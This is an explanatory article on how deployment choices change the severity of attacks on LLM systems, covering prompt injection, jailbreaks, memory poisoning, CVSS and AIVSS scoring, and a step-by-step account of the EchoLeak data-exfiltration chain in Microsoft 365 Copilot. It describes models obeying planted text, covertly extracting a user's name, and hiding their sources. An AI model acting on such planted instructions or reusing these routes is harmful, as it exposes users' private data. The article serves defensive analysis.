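# How deployment and design choices change the severity of attacks on LLM systems, and when they remove a threat

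## What makes an attack severe, and what it means to remove one

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. People usually use an LLM through a product such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or an email summariser, in which ordinary software assembles the model's input and decides what happens to its output. The model and that software together form an LLM system. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also includes in the system its prompts, retrieval components (which fetch documents and add them to the input), memory stores, interfaces to tools and the people who operate it. A tool is a function that the model can call, by producing text in an agreed format, to read data or change something outside itself. An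 agent is a system in which the model chooses such calls over several steps.

The severity of an attack on an LLM system depends on how much harm it can do and how easily someone can carry it out. Much of the difference in severity between attacks comes from the product rather than the model. As Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out, the same string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with write access to a database. Scoring schemes such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turn such judgments into a number from 0 to 10, but the number doesn't indicate whether a different design would have made the attack impossible or only less frequent.

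### Instructions and data in one stream

Many of these attacks exploit the way a model receives its input. In an email summariser, for example, the software appends each message to the developer's instruction ("Summarise the following message"), and the model processes both as a single string. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) points out that nothing stops an adversary from writing instructions in the part meant for data.

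Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries fixed this by having the developer send the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database engine never interprets those contents as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such fix. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve the application. Inside the model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", so the instruction to score the CV and the line hidden in it are the same kind of input.

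Developers use tags to mark which parts of a chat model's input come from the user, a tool, and so on, and they train the model to give tool output less authority. The tags make the model less likely to obey instructions in tool output, but they can't guarantee that it won't. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how strongly the tags affect the model's internal activations. They wrapped identical web text in each of five role tags and trained a small classifier to recover the role from the activations. Because the text was identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in which everything was inside user tags, including passages in the style of the model's own reasoning. The classifier gave those passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and 2% of being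 user text, so style outweighed the tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where confusion between roles was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The gardening figures come from one open model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others.

### The attacks and who they harm

The vocabulary for attacks on LLM systems is not tidy, and a single incident can involve several of the terms below.

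| Attack | What the attacker does | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A user words a request so that the model produces what its safeguards forbid. | People against whom someone uses the output, and the provider whose rules it breaks |
| Direct prompt injection | A user types instructions that displace the developer's. | Chiefly the company that runs the product |
| Indirect prompt injection | Someone plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the system reads on another person's behalf. | The person the system works for, and often their contacts |
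| Data leakage | Someone gets the system to reveal private text, such as training data, hidden prompts, stored documents or another user's messages. | The people and firms the data concerns |
| Poisoning | Someone alters what the model learns from or will later look up: training data, a document collection, an assistant's saved memory. | Anyone who later relies on the output |
| Model theft | Someone copies the file of numbers that defines the model, or trains an imitation on its answers. | The model's owner, and others if the copy runs without safeguards |

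Memory poisoning can take effect long after the attack. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia describes how an attacker plants a false fact in an assistant's memory once, and the assistant acts on it weeks later in a conversation the attacker has no part in. He adds that demonstrations have come more from security researchers than from criminals.

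Early work on prompt injection mostly assumed that the attacker and the user were the same person. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for* and gave the first full statement of indirect prompt injection. They described how planted text can reach a model through web pages that a search returns, emails sent to an assistant, or text that a user copies from a hostile site. It can also arrive in stages, with a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. They tested the attack on mock assistants with prepared data and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, where they hid text in the code of a page open in the browser.

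Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but similar text got through when it came from a web page. In one session, the planted text instructed the model to extract the user's real name without raising suspicion, without specifying how. The model asked about plans for tomorrow, then about work, then whether the user wrote under a pen name, and finally offered a link with the name scrambled inside it. The industry has since replaced the models used in these demonstrations, but the delivery routes have not changed much. The demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they occur.

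### One summariser in four deployments

An attack of this sort needs three things. The attacker needs a way in, meaning some means of getting text in front of the model. The system has to hold something worth taking or changing. And there must be a route from the model's output to the harm. Take away any one of them and the attack fails, however easily the planted text steers the model. (The programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a narrower list of the same type, for data theft.)

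In the plainest version of an email summariser, the user pastes a message into a box and reads a summary in plain text. A stranger who wrote the message can attack the program only if the user chooses to paste it. The stranger has little to steal, because they already know what the message says. They can do harm by changing the summary to mislead the reader, who may then believe that a false invoice is genuine. For private correspondence this is usually a nuisance, but it is more serious when someone bases a decision on the summary, as the recruiter does.

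Once the program can read the inbox, anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model without the user doing anything. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has already found phishing emails aimed at both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The inbox also contains plenty worth stealing, such as old contracts, password-reset messages and one-time login codes. Getting this data out is still difficult if the summary window doesn't load images automatically. The summary goes only to the owner of the inbox, so the model would have to persuade the owner to click a link that carries the data, as in the Bing Chat session. If the window does load images automatically, an image address containing stolen text becomes an outbound channel, a route by which data leaves the system, without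 anyone clicking anything.

If the program has permission to send email, a planted message can tell the model to find the latest login code and mail it to a stranger, without any person having to act on the output. David C estimates the impact of an injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested five hijacks on an agent that ran on a late-2024 Claude model. The average success rate was 57%, but that average is a poor guide to severity because the hijacks varied widely in the damage they could do. They ranged from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to mailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The file theft succeeded comparatively rarely, while running a malicious script,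 which can make almost any other attack possible, succeeded often.

Offering the same program to a whole company worsens all three conditions. Each mailbox gives attackers another way in. If the service runs under one account that can open every mailbox, a single planted message puts them all at risk. Separate permissions for each user would limit the thief to one mailbox at a time. An injection can also spread, because employees email each other. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this with a mock email assistant that read a hostile message, looked up the user's address book and forwarded the message to the contacts, where other assistants could read it. A filter that trusts internal senders would let such a message through because it comes from a colleague.

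### The test for removal

A design removes an attack if, under stated assumptions, the attack cannot succeed whatever the model outputs. A defence reduces an attack if it makes the attack rarer, harder to carry out or less harmful, but still possible. We can tell the two apart by assuming that the attacker chooses every word of the model's output and can include anything the model has read. If the harm can still happen, the attack has not been removed.

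Suppose the company wants to stop planted instructions from making the model email company data to outsiders. It could train the model to ignore instructions inside emails. Under the test, the attacker chooses the model's words regardless of training, so this only reduces the threat. It could ask the user to approve each message before it goes out. That helps a good deal, but tired users approve messages they shouldn't, so this also only reduces the threat. Or it could take the choice of recipient away from the model by having the software send every summary to the user's own address, which is stored in a settings file the model cannot write to. An attacker who dictates the whole output could still fill the summary with stolen text, but it would go only to the user, so this removes the threat.

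The last design removes one attack, which is using the send function to mail data to an outside address. This holds only if the surrounding code has no bug that lets text from the summary alter the recipient field, the user's account does not forward its mail elsewhere, and the mail program does not fetch images or links on its own. Someone has to check each of these assumptions. The summary can still be false or contain links that a reader might click. The test therefore cannot confirm that the design is "secure against prompt injection", because that claim specifies neither the harm nor the assumptions. The design also prevents the program from answering anyone's mail.

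Most of this reasoning resembles that of David C, who prefers building safeguards in ordinary, predictable software to trying to keep hostile text away from the model. He repeats a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. A company would not let a stranger send mail from its accounts, so a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to do so either.

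Yet he also warns readers to beware of products that claim to stop prompt injection, and says the most anyone can hope to do is lower its likelihood or impact. This conflicts less than it seems to with the idea that a threat can be removed, because he is speaking of the weakness in the model, which survives every measure described above. In the fixed-recipient design, the model is as easy to mislead as before, but misleading it no longer leads to one particular harm.

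The test also shows the limits of redesign. The harm from a jailbreak often lies in the output itself, such as usable instructions for making a weapon. If the attacker writes the entire prompt and can read the output, no change to the permissions around the model will prevent that harm.

### Why a low success rate is not removal

Developers usually report a defence's strength as an attack success rate, and some of these rates are now very low. The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on a result in Anthropic's July 2026 safety report on its model Claude Opus 5. With extra safeguards switched on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, at ten attempts each. This is a real achievement, but it covers only 1,290 particular attempts. The safeguards classify text and actions as suspicious or not, and classifiers make mistakes. Even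 if the attempts were all independent, zero successes in 1,290 would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.23% (the upper 95% limit).

Small rates grow with repetition. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

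$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that when $p$ = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 99.3% after 500. A defence that is ten times better, with $p$ = 0.1%, reduces the chance after 500 attempts to 39%, but it reaches 99.3% again after 5,000 attempts, which is not many for email. The number of attempts, $n$, stops mattering only when $p$ = 0. A rate of 1% is not artificially bad, since Anthropic measured 1.4% for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in browser use with improved safeguards.

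An attack can succeed through repetition alone. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small and now old model, without ever changing the wording. With one try per request, their strictest evaluator for that test, another language model, judged none of the answers a success. With 100 tries per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests. Half is probably too high, because some of the answers were incoherent and the evaluator had 100 chances per request to wrongly count an answer as a success, but it is still far above zero.

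The formula's weak points are its assumptions that attempts are independent and that $p$ is the same everywhere. Suppose that 2% of attempts succeed against half of all targets and none succeed against the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 500 attempts on a randomly chosen target succeeds is now about 50% instead of 99.3%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) formally distinguishes an attacker who picks a new target at random for each attempt, and so faces the average rate every time, from one who repeatedly attacks a single target and faces that target's own rate, which may be far from the average.

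Successful attacks cluster this way in real tests. In a set of coding tests on Claude Opus 5 without extra safeguards, Anthropic let an automated attacker make 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. The attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios, whereas it would have done so in about 27 if the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed.

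Part of the reason may be that automated tools produce variations of the same attack, so thousands of attempts may include rather few independent ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model separately on the successful attacks of two different tools. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger set (7,132 attacks) in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the model trained on the smaller set (4,282 attacks). The researchers attribute this at least partly to many of the attacks in the larger set being the same trick reworded. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the team had picked them for being easy to break, but the same pattern appeared in three of its four set-ups.

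The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers improve their methods. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for the late-2024 Claude model, the success rate rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81%. The model was the same throughout, so a measured $p$ applies only to a particular combination of model and attack. However, Anthropic notes that its tests favour the attacker, since a real attacker usually cannot practise on the target and is more likely to be detected with each repeated attempt.

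Dependence between attempts also affects how much the number of hijacked assistants varies at the company with 500 mailboxes. At $p$ = 1%, one hostile email sent to everybody hijacks five assistants on average. If the assistants fail independently, the number will nearly always be between one and ten. If they all run the same model with the same settings, they tend to fail together. In the extreme case, the email does nothing 99 times out of 100 and compromises all 500 mailboxes the other time.

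## The same threats scored in four deployments

An attack's success rate doesn't measure how much damage the attack does or what an attacker needs to try it. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) estimates both for 52 threats, then scores the threats to four particular deployments. The team compiled the 52 threats, along with 47 defences, from industry guidance and a systematic review of 198 papers. Their search of four databases returned 2,217 references. After removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, they read the remaining 436 papers in full, kept 156 that propose an attack or a defence, and found the other 42 by following citations.

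### A string that describes a deployment

Moia and colleagues write each deployment as a string of nine codes separated by slashes. The string for the chatbot on a user's device begins with `ST:O/UC:CB`, where `ST:O` means the stage is operation and `UC:CB` means the use case is a chatbot. The other seven codes are design choices. For instance, `DI:D` means that the system runs on the device. The table lists the values of these seven codes for all four deployments. Three of the seven don't apply while a company is still developing a model.

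| Design choice | Developing a chatbot model | Chatbot on a user's device | Cloud application | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of training data (DP) | Public | Public | Public and private | Public and private |
| Where the system runs (DI) | Company premises | The device | Device and cloud | Device and cloud |
| Software libraries (SL) | Open-source and in-house | Open-source | Open-source and in-house | Open-source and in-house |
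| Shared infrastructure (SI) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Origin of prompts (IO) | n/a | Typed by the user | Written by the application | Text or voice |
| Access to resources (AR) | n/a | None | Tools and the internet | Tools, stored data and device sensors |
| Continuous learning (CL) | n/a | None | From user feedback | Federated |

The cloud application solves math problems. It turns a user's problem into a prompt, the model writes a program that computes the answer, and the application runs the program. The agent is a personal assistant that plans tasks, remembers earlier ones, and can read data such as the phone's location. It uses federated learning, in which many devices each train on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central model.

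### How the scores move

For each deployment, the team went through STRIDE, a standard checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (acting without leaving a trace), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They scored each threat with CVSS 3.1. The *Vulnerability Metrics* page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database lists scores of 0.1 to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or above as critical. The table below gives a selection of the scores. A dash means the deployment has no entry for that threat, and two numbers are scores for two ways of carrying out the attack.

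| Threat | Developing a chatbot model | Chatbot on a user's device | Cloud application | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating the user | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.4 | – |
| Remote code execution | – | – | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Reverse engineering of the model | – | 5.6 / 4.0 | – | – |
| Poisoning through continuous learning | – | – | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Hidden voice command | – | – | – | 7.4 |
| Impersonating a software vendor | 8.9 | – | – | – |

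Impersonating the user is easier in the cloud application because an attacker can do it from anywhere, for example with a stolen API key (a secret string that identifies a customer to the service). On a device, the attacker needs the device itself or malware running on it, so the score falls from 6.4 to 5.0. The 4.8 for development is for a different attack with the same name, in which someone poses as an ordinary contributor to public websites to corrupt the training data.

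In remote code execution, an attacker gets someone else's computer to run a program the attacker chose. In the cloud application, the attacker submits a problem worded so that the model writes malicious code, which the application then runs. In the agent, the attacker hides an instruction in an email to the victim. The on-device chatbot has no entry for this attack because it has no tools and only displays text.

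Moia and colleagues state that reverse engineering of the model threatens only models on users' devices. Someone who has the model's file on their own device can study its weights (the numbers that define the model), strip out its safeguards, or use what they learn to attack other devices that run the same model. The paper also lists "reverse engineering" for the cloud application (4.6) and the agent (4.8), but the target there is the client app on the user's phone and the API keys inside it.

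The highest score in any of the four deployments is 8.9. It is for an attack that has little to do with language models, in which the attacker poses as a trusted supplier of software that the company uses to build its model.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of any one design choice. All seven choices change between the on-device chatbot and the cloud application. We can still tell which one matters for remote code execution, because the attack works by having the application run the model's output. The drop from 6.4 to 5.0 for impersonation is harder to attribute to one choice, since the application also shares its infrastructure and holds private data. The use case, the origin of prompts, the resources the model can reach and the form of learning all change between the application and the agent, yet the score for remote code execution stays at 7.1.

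A dash is weak evidence that a design has removed a threat. The authors say their modelling is not exhaustive, and some gaps are plainly oversights or results of how they grouped the threats. The agent has no entry for impersonating the user, although someone who stole the user's password could give it orders. It also has fewer entries than the cloud application (11 against 14), even though it can do more.

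### The arithmetic of a score

FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, defines a base score from eight choices. Four describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be (attack vector, $AV$), whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control (attack complexity, $AC$), what access the attacker needs beforehand (privileges required, $PR$), and whether a user has to do something (user interaction, $UI$). Three rate the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability ($C$, $I$ and $A$) as none, low or high. The last, scope, is "changed" if the harm reaches systems that the flawed component should have no authority over.

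Each choice has a fixed numerical weight. The formula, which Inventive HQ's *CVSS v3.1 Calculator* sets out in full, first combines the three harms into an impact sub-score:

$$ISS = 1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)$$

The impact then depends on the scope:

$$\text{Impact} = \begin{cases} 6.42 \times ISS & \text{scope unchanged}\\ 7.52\,(ISS-0.029)-3.25\,(ISS-0.02)^{15} & \text{scope changed}\end{cases}$$

Exploitability is a product:

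$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

If the impact is zero or less, the score is 0. Otherwise the score is the sum of impact and exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope has changed, then capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

Besides the scores for the four deployments, Moia and colleagues give every threat a general score, with the choices behind it. For remote code execution they chose a network attack (0.85), high complexity (0.44), no privileges (0.85), user interaction required (0.62), changed scope, and high impact on all three counts (0.56 each). This gives

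$$ISS = 1-0.44^3 = 0.915$$

$$\text{Impact} = 7.52 \times 0.886 - 3.25 \times 0.895^{15} = 6.05$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.44 \times 0.85 \times 0.62 = 1.62$$

$$1.08 \times (6.05 + 1.62) = 8.28,$$

which rounds up to 8.3, the published figure.

Suppose the developer runs the model's code in a sealed environment that contains little worth stealing or breaking. Moia and colleagues recommend this kind of isolation but don't score it. If the seal holds, the scope is unchanged and each impact is low (0.22). The attack is as easy as before, so exploitability stays at 1.62. The impact falls to $6.42 \times (1-0.78^3) = 3.37$, and the score falls to 5.0.

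| Effects of the code, with the attack equally easy | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Scope changed, all impacts high | 6.05 | 8.3 |
| Scope unchanged, all impacts high | 5.87 | 7.5 |
| Scope unchanged, all impacts low | 3.37 | 5.0 |
| No impact | 0 | 0 |

Making an attack harder lowers its score less than reducing its effects does. If we keep the effects of the 8.3 attack and set the other four choices to their most difficult values, so that the attacker also needs physical access and high privileges, the score is still 6.8. The formula adds exploitability to impact, so difficulty doesn't reduce the impact part of the score. The hardest possible attack with the smallest possible effect still scores 1.6, and the score is 0 only when there is no impact.

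The formula agrees with the test for removal in this respect, but it doesn't check the assessor's entries, so a 0 is only as reliable as the assessor's reasons for entering "none" three times.

The scores for the four deployments come without the choices that produced them, so the 7.1 for remote code execution is hard to interpret. One way to get 7.1 is to assume an attacker with a low-level account whose code does severe damage but stays inside the application (scope unchanged, all impacts high). Another is to assume the same attacker, but with code that escapes into other systems and steals data there while doing little other damage (scope changed, one impact high and two low). A developer would want to know which the assessors assumed, because isolation already contains the code in the first case but has failed in the second.

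### "Completely" mitigated, with no "silver bullet"

Moia and colleagues write that appropriate design choices leave some threats "completely mitigated". This seems to conflict with their other conclusion, that no "silver bullet" stops all attacks or even one whole class of them. They recommend defence in depth, which means layering several imperfect protections.

The two are compatible, because a design choice can close one route to a harm while others stay open. Moving a model from the device to a server prevents attackers from reverse engineering the file. But reverse engineering is one of six threats that the paper classifies as extraction. Another is replication, in which the attacker trains a copy on the model's answers, and it still works against a server. The server's owner can limit the number of questions, which the maker of an on-device model can't do, but a limit only slows the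 attacker.

The authors don't list the threats they regard as completely mitigated, and their chart of defences uses the same mark for techniques that reduce an attack and techniques that stop it. We can still apply the test for removal to their examples by assuming the attacker dictates the model's output and asking whether the harm follows.

The on-device chatbot removes the threat of remote code execution through the model's output. An attacker can make the model write any program, but nothing will run it. This assumes that the chat window displays text without interpreting it and that the software handling the text has no exploitable bug. Hostile code can still run in other ways. A user may copy the program out of the window and run it. The paper also notes that an attacker can hide malware in a model's file, so that the code runs when the software loads the model, before anyone has typed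 a prompt. The user gives up everything a tool could have done, including getting the correct answer to a calculation.

Poisoning through continuous learning is another threat that a design choice can remove, and perhaps the clearest case. In the cloud application, attackers can submit dishonest ratings that the developer later uses for retraining. In the agent, they can control some of the devices that send in changes. Neither attack affects a model that never learns from its users. The developer has to make sure that no other process later collects the conversations for training, and loses an easy way to improve the model. Poisoning of the original training data remains possible.

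A hidden voice command is a sound that people can't hear or don't notice but that speech-recognition software transcribes as an instruction. Accepting only typed text also removes this threat, because the system has no microphone to attack, but people who need or prefer to speak to the system can't.

Reverse engineering passes the test if the model exists only on a server and the attacker is someone holding the user's device. Moving the model to a server brings in other attackers, though. The cloud application has entries for dishonest insiders (6.3), attackers who redirect users to a fake server (5.1), and attackers who exploit poor isolation between customers of the same cloud (6.4), none of which appear for the on-device chatbot. The user's data also has to leave the device, whereas a local model can keep all of it there.

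The drop in the impersonation score from 6.4 to 5.0 reflects a threat that is reduced but not removed, since malware on the device can still make requests in the user's name. If the environment in which code runs contains anything of value, sealing it off and giving the code few permissions also reduces the threat without removing it, as the 5.0 in the worked example indicates. The paper describes these measures as attenuating the risk.

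Indirect prompt injection can still reach a model that has no internet access. In one attack the paper describes, copied prompt injection, a user pastes text from a website into the chatbot without noticing the instructions that the site's styling hides in it. The general score for this attack is 6.4. Without internet access, the attacker can reach the model only with a user's help. If the chatbot also has no tools or stored data, the planted text can do little beyond distorting the answer.

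### How far to trust the numbers

Moia and colleagues describe their scores as interpretations, "serving as references rather than exact measurements". They assume throughout that the system has the weakness being attacked and that its protections are missing or badly configured. A score therefore estimates how bad an attack would be against a vulnerable system. A model that resists 99% of injections and one that resists 30% could receive the same score, so measured success rates are separate evidence.

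The team also scored every threat with the Risk Rating method of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit group that publishes security guidance. This method rates twelve factors from 0 to 9, including some that CVSS leaves out, such as the attacker's motive. The two methods often give different severity ratings. Six threats are critical under the OWASP method, but none are under CVSS. Stealing an API key, for example, is critical under the OWASP method but medium, at 5.8, under CVSS.

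Some of the CVSS rankings are odd. Most jailbreaks have a general score of 7.6, slightly above the 7.5 for an infection that spreads from one agent to another. The infection has the larger impact, but jailbreaks score higher because they are easier to carry out, with an exploitability of 2.8 against 1.6. CVSS was designed for software flaws and has no separate entry for harm that a person does with the output. The authors count a jailbreak as a severe loss of the model's integrity because the model no longer behaves as its developers intended, so the rating is the same whether the output is a rude poem or instructions for making a bomb.

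At least one of the authors' explanations contradicts their own figures. They say that "token wasting", in which a thief runs up charges on a stolen API key, scores higher on a device than in general because the attacker needs no privileges instead of high ones. But the score falls from 6.9 in general to 4.8 on a device, and the general score already assumes no privileges. The error is small, but readers can detect it only because the paper lists the inputs to its general scores.

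More basically, the authors point out that none of CVSS's eight metrics counts the possible attackers. A company that runs a model in a third-party cloud has to trust the provider's staff as well as its own, so more insiders could misuse their access. CVSS still rates the threat the same as if the company ran the model on its own servers. The authors say other methods have the same defect, but the OWASP Risk Rating does have a factor for the size of the group an attacker might come from. Its categories are broad, so it would capture only part of the difference.

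Using base scores for this comparison is debatable. According to FIRST's user guide, base metrics describe qualities of a flaw that are constant "across user environments", and separate environmental metrics cover what is particular to one user's set-up. Moia and colleagues left out the environmental metrics as too specific to individual businesses, and changed the base choices from one deployment to the next. One can defend this because an on-device chatbot and a cloud agent are different products, but a company can't learn much about its own installation from the results.

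*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) explains the formula's strange constants. The maintainers of CVSS sorted a set of real flaws into five levels of severity by judgment, then looked for an equation that reproduced their sorting. The specification didn't include the data. To check the result, Mell and colleagues had twelve experts from the maintainers' group compare 66 combinations of choices, which cover 90% of the flaws in the US national database. They merged the experts' judgments by a voting procedure and looked for the scores closest to CVSS that fully agreed with the merged judgments. The published scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

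This is good evidence that the equation reflects its maintainers' judgment. It doesn't show that flaws with higher scores do more harm in practice, and the 66 combinations came from records of conventional software. For a language model, choosing the inputs adds more uncertainty than the equation does. In the worked example, changing the impact from high to low moved the score by 2.5 points, about six times the equation's largest error.

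### Scoring schemes for agents

OWASP has since developed a scheme for agents, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). OWASP issued version 0.5 in 2025, and Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, gives 19 March 2026 as the date of version 0.8. The newer version starts from the score $B$ that a flaw receives under CVSS 4.0, and adds part of the distance between $B$ and 10:

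$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[B + (10-B)\times\frac{F}{10}\times T\right]\times M$$

$F$ is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include how much the agent can do without approval, how powerful its tools are, how long it remembers things, whether it can take on different identities and whether it works with other agents. $T$ is 1 if attackers exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit and 0.5 if no exploit is known. $M$ ranges from 1 for weak mitigations to 0.67 for strong ones.

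In one OWASP example, an attacker sends a message to a customer-service agent, which passes it to other agents, causing them to fail. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1. The ten factors add up to 8, $T$ is 0.97 and there are no mitigations, so the result is $7.1 + 2.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.97 = 9.35$, reported as 9.4.

OWASP's method improves on the scores in *LLM in the Middle* by requiring the assessor to write down which features of the deployment raise the risk. OWASP concludes that if a flaw scores 2.1 by itself and 7.1 in an agent, the remedy is to restrict the agent's tools, memory or freedom to act, since patching the flaw will barely help. The change to CVSS 4.0 also helps by replacing the single choice about scope with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to the systems connected to it. This would settle the ambiguity in the 7.1 for remote code execution. The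 older scores can't be used as inputs because OWASP rules out scores from CVSS 3.1.

The formula is less useful for telling serious threats apart. Its first four worked examples score 9.9, 9.7, 9.4 and 10.0, all critical, and OWASP advises against ranking threats by decimal differences within a severity band. The project is drafting a companion method, based on decision trees, that would lead to a recommended action.

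The formula handles removed threats badly. OWASP sets the lowest value of $M$ at 0.67 because it judges that no mitigation can fully eliminate the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. That is reasonable for filters and training, but it doesn't fit a design in which the harmful action is unavailable. The agent that scored 9.9 is one that an attacker turns against internal systems through its tools. If we take away every tool by setting the tool factor to 0, the score is still 9.9 unless the assessor also lowers the CVSS score. A flaw with no impact, for which $B$ is 0, would score 8.7 in the same agent, because the formula adds most of the difference between $B$ and 10 whatever the value of $B$. An assessor who has established that an attack can achieve nothing would have to record that outside the formula, by taking the threat off the list and stating the assumptions under which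 it stays off.

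## Retrieval with a way out: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's own material. It searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, adds what it finds to the model's input, and writes an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security discovered that an outsider could steal some of this material by emailing the employee. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

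Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account. "Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to open the email or follow a link, only to keep asking Copilot ordinary questions. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft the same month. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the repair to May and the public disclosure to 11 June. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. Ravia also knew of no affected customers.

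Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Copilot now strips some kinds of links and images from incoming external email, and that Microsoft added options to keep external messages out of certain answers. They worked only from public information and didn't test either change.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a critical CVSS base score of 9.3. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the ratings behind the score: an easy attack over the network that needs no account and no action by the user, with a changed scope, high harm to confidentiality and low harm to integrity. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* also lists a score of 7.5, based on an unchanged scope and no harm to integrity. Changing the scope alone raises 7.5 to 8.6, and the harm to integrity accounts for the rest. Assessors can reasonably disagree about the scope,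 because Copilot had permission to read the victim's files but not to send them to an outsider.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

The attack depended on a chain of conditions, and Microsoft had safeguards at most of them.

| What had to happen | Safeguard | Why it did not hold |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email enters the mailbox that Copilot searches. | A classifier that looks for planted instructions | The text read like a request to the employee and never mentioned AI. |
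| Copilot retrieves the email when the employee asks about something else. | None reported | The email was long and touched on many workplace topics, so it matched many questions. |
| The model follows the email and picks out private data from the rest of its input. | None reported outside the model | The email and the private files were part of the same input. |
| The answer contains an outside address with the data inside it. | A filter that removes outside links | The filter missed some of the notations for writing a link. |
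| The browser loads that address as an image. | A list of sites from which the page may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch an outside address on request. |
| The employee notices nothing. | Copilot's references to its sources | The model obeyed an instruction not to mention the email. |

The attacker could take anything in the model's input, including the chat history, the documents Copilot had fetched, and the names of the user and the company. The input held only some of the company's files, but the email told the model to pick the most sensitive item in it. Ravia calls this kind of attack an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use data that the text's author has no right to see.

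Stricter user permissions would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the attacker used the victim's access to steal files the victim was allowed to see. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports advice from specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, to filter documents by the user's permissions before they reach the model. That filter prevents an employee from reading a colleague's salary through the assistant, but it would have let the files stolen in EchoLeak through.

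Aim's first version of the attack required the employee to click a link. The researchers replaced the link with an image so that no click was needed, but the list of approved sites then blocked the request. They searched the approved sites for one that would forward the request. They found a SharePoint service that worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and then the Teams service, which required no invitation.

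Unlike the classifier and the model, the link filter and the list of approved sites could have removed the threat, because they are ordinary software that applies the same rule whatever the model writes. They failed because they relied on two false assumptions, that the filter recognised every way to write a link and that no approved service would pass a request on to an unapproved one. Microsoft had already described this kind of attack in a post on its defences, in which an email makes an assistant search for messages about password resets and send out their contents by fetching an image.

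### Changing one design choice at a time

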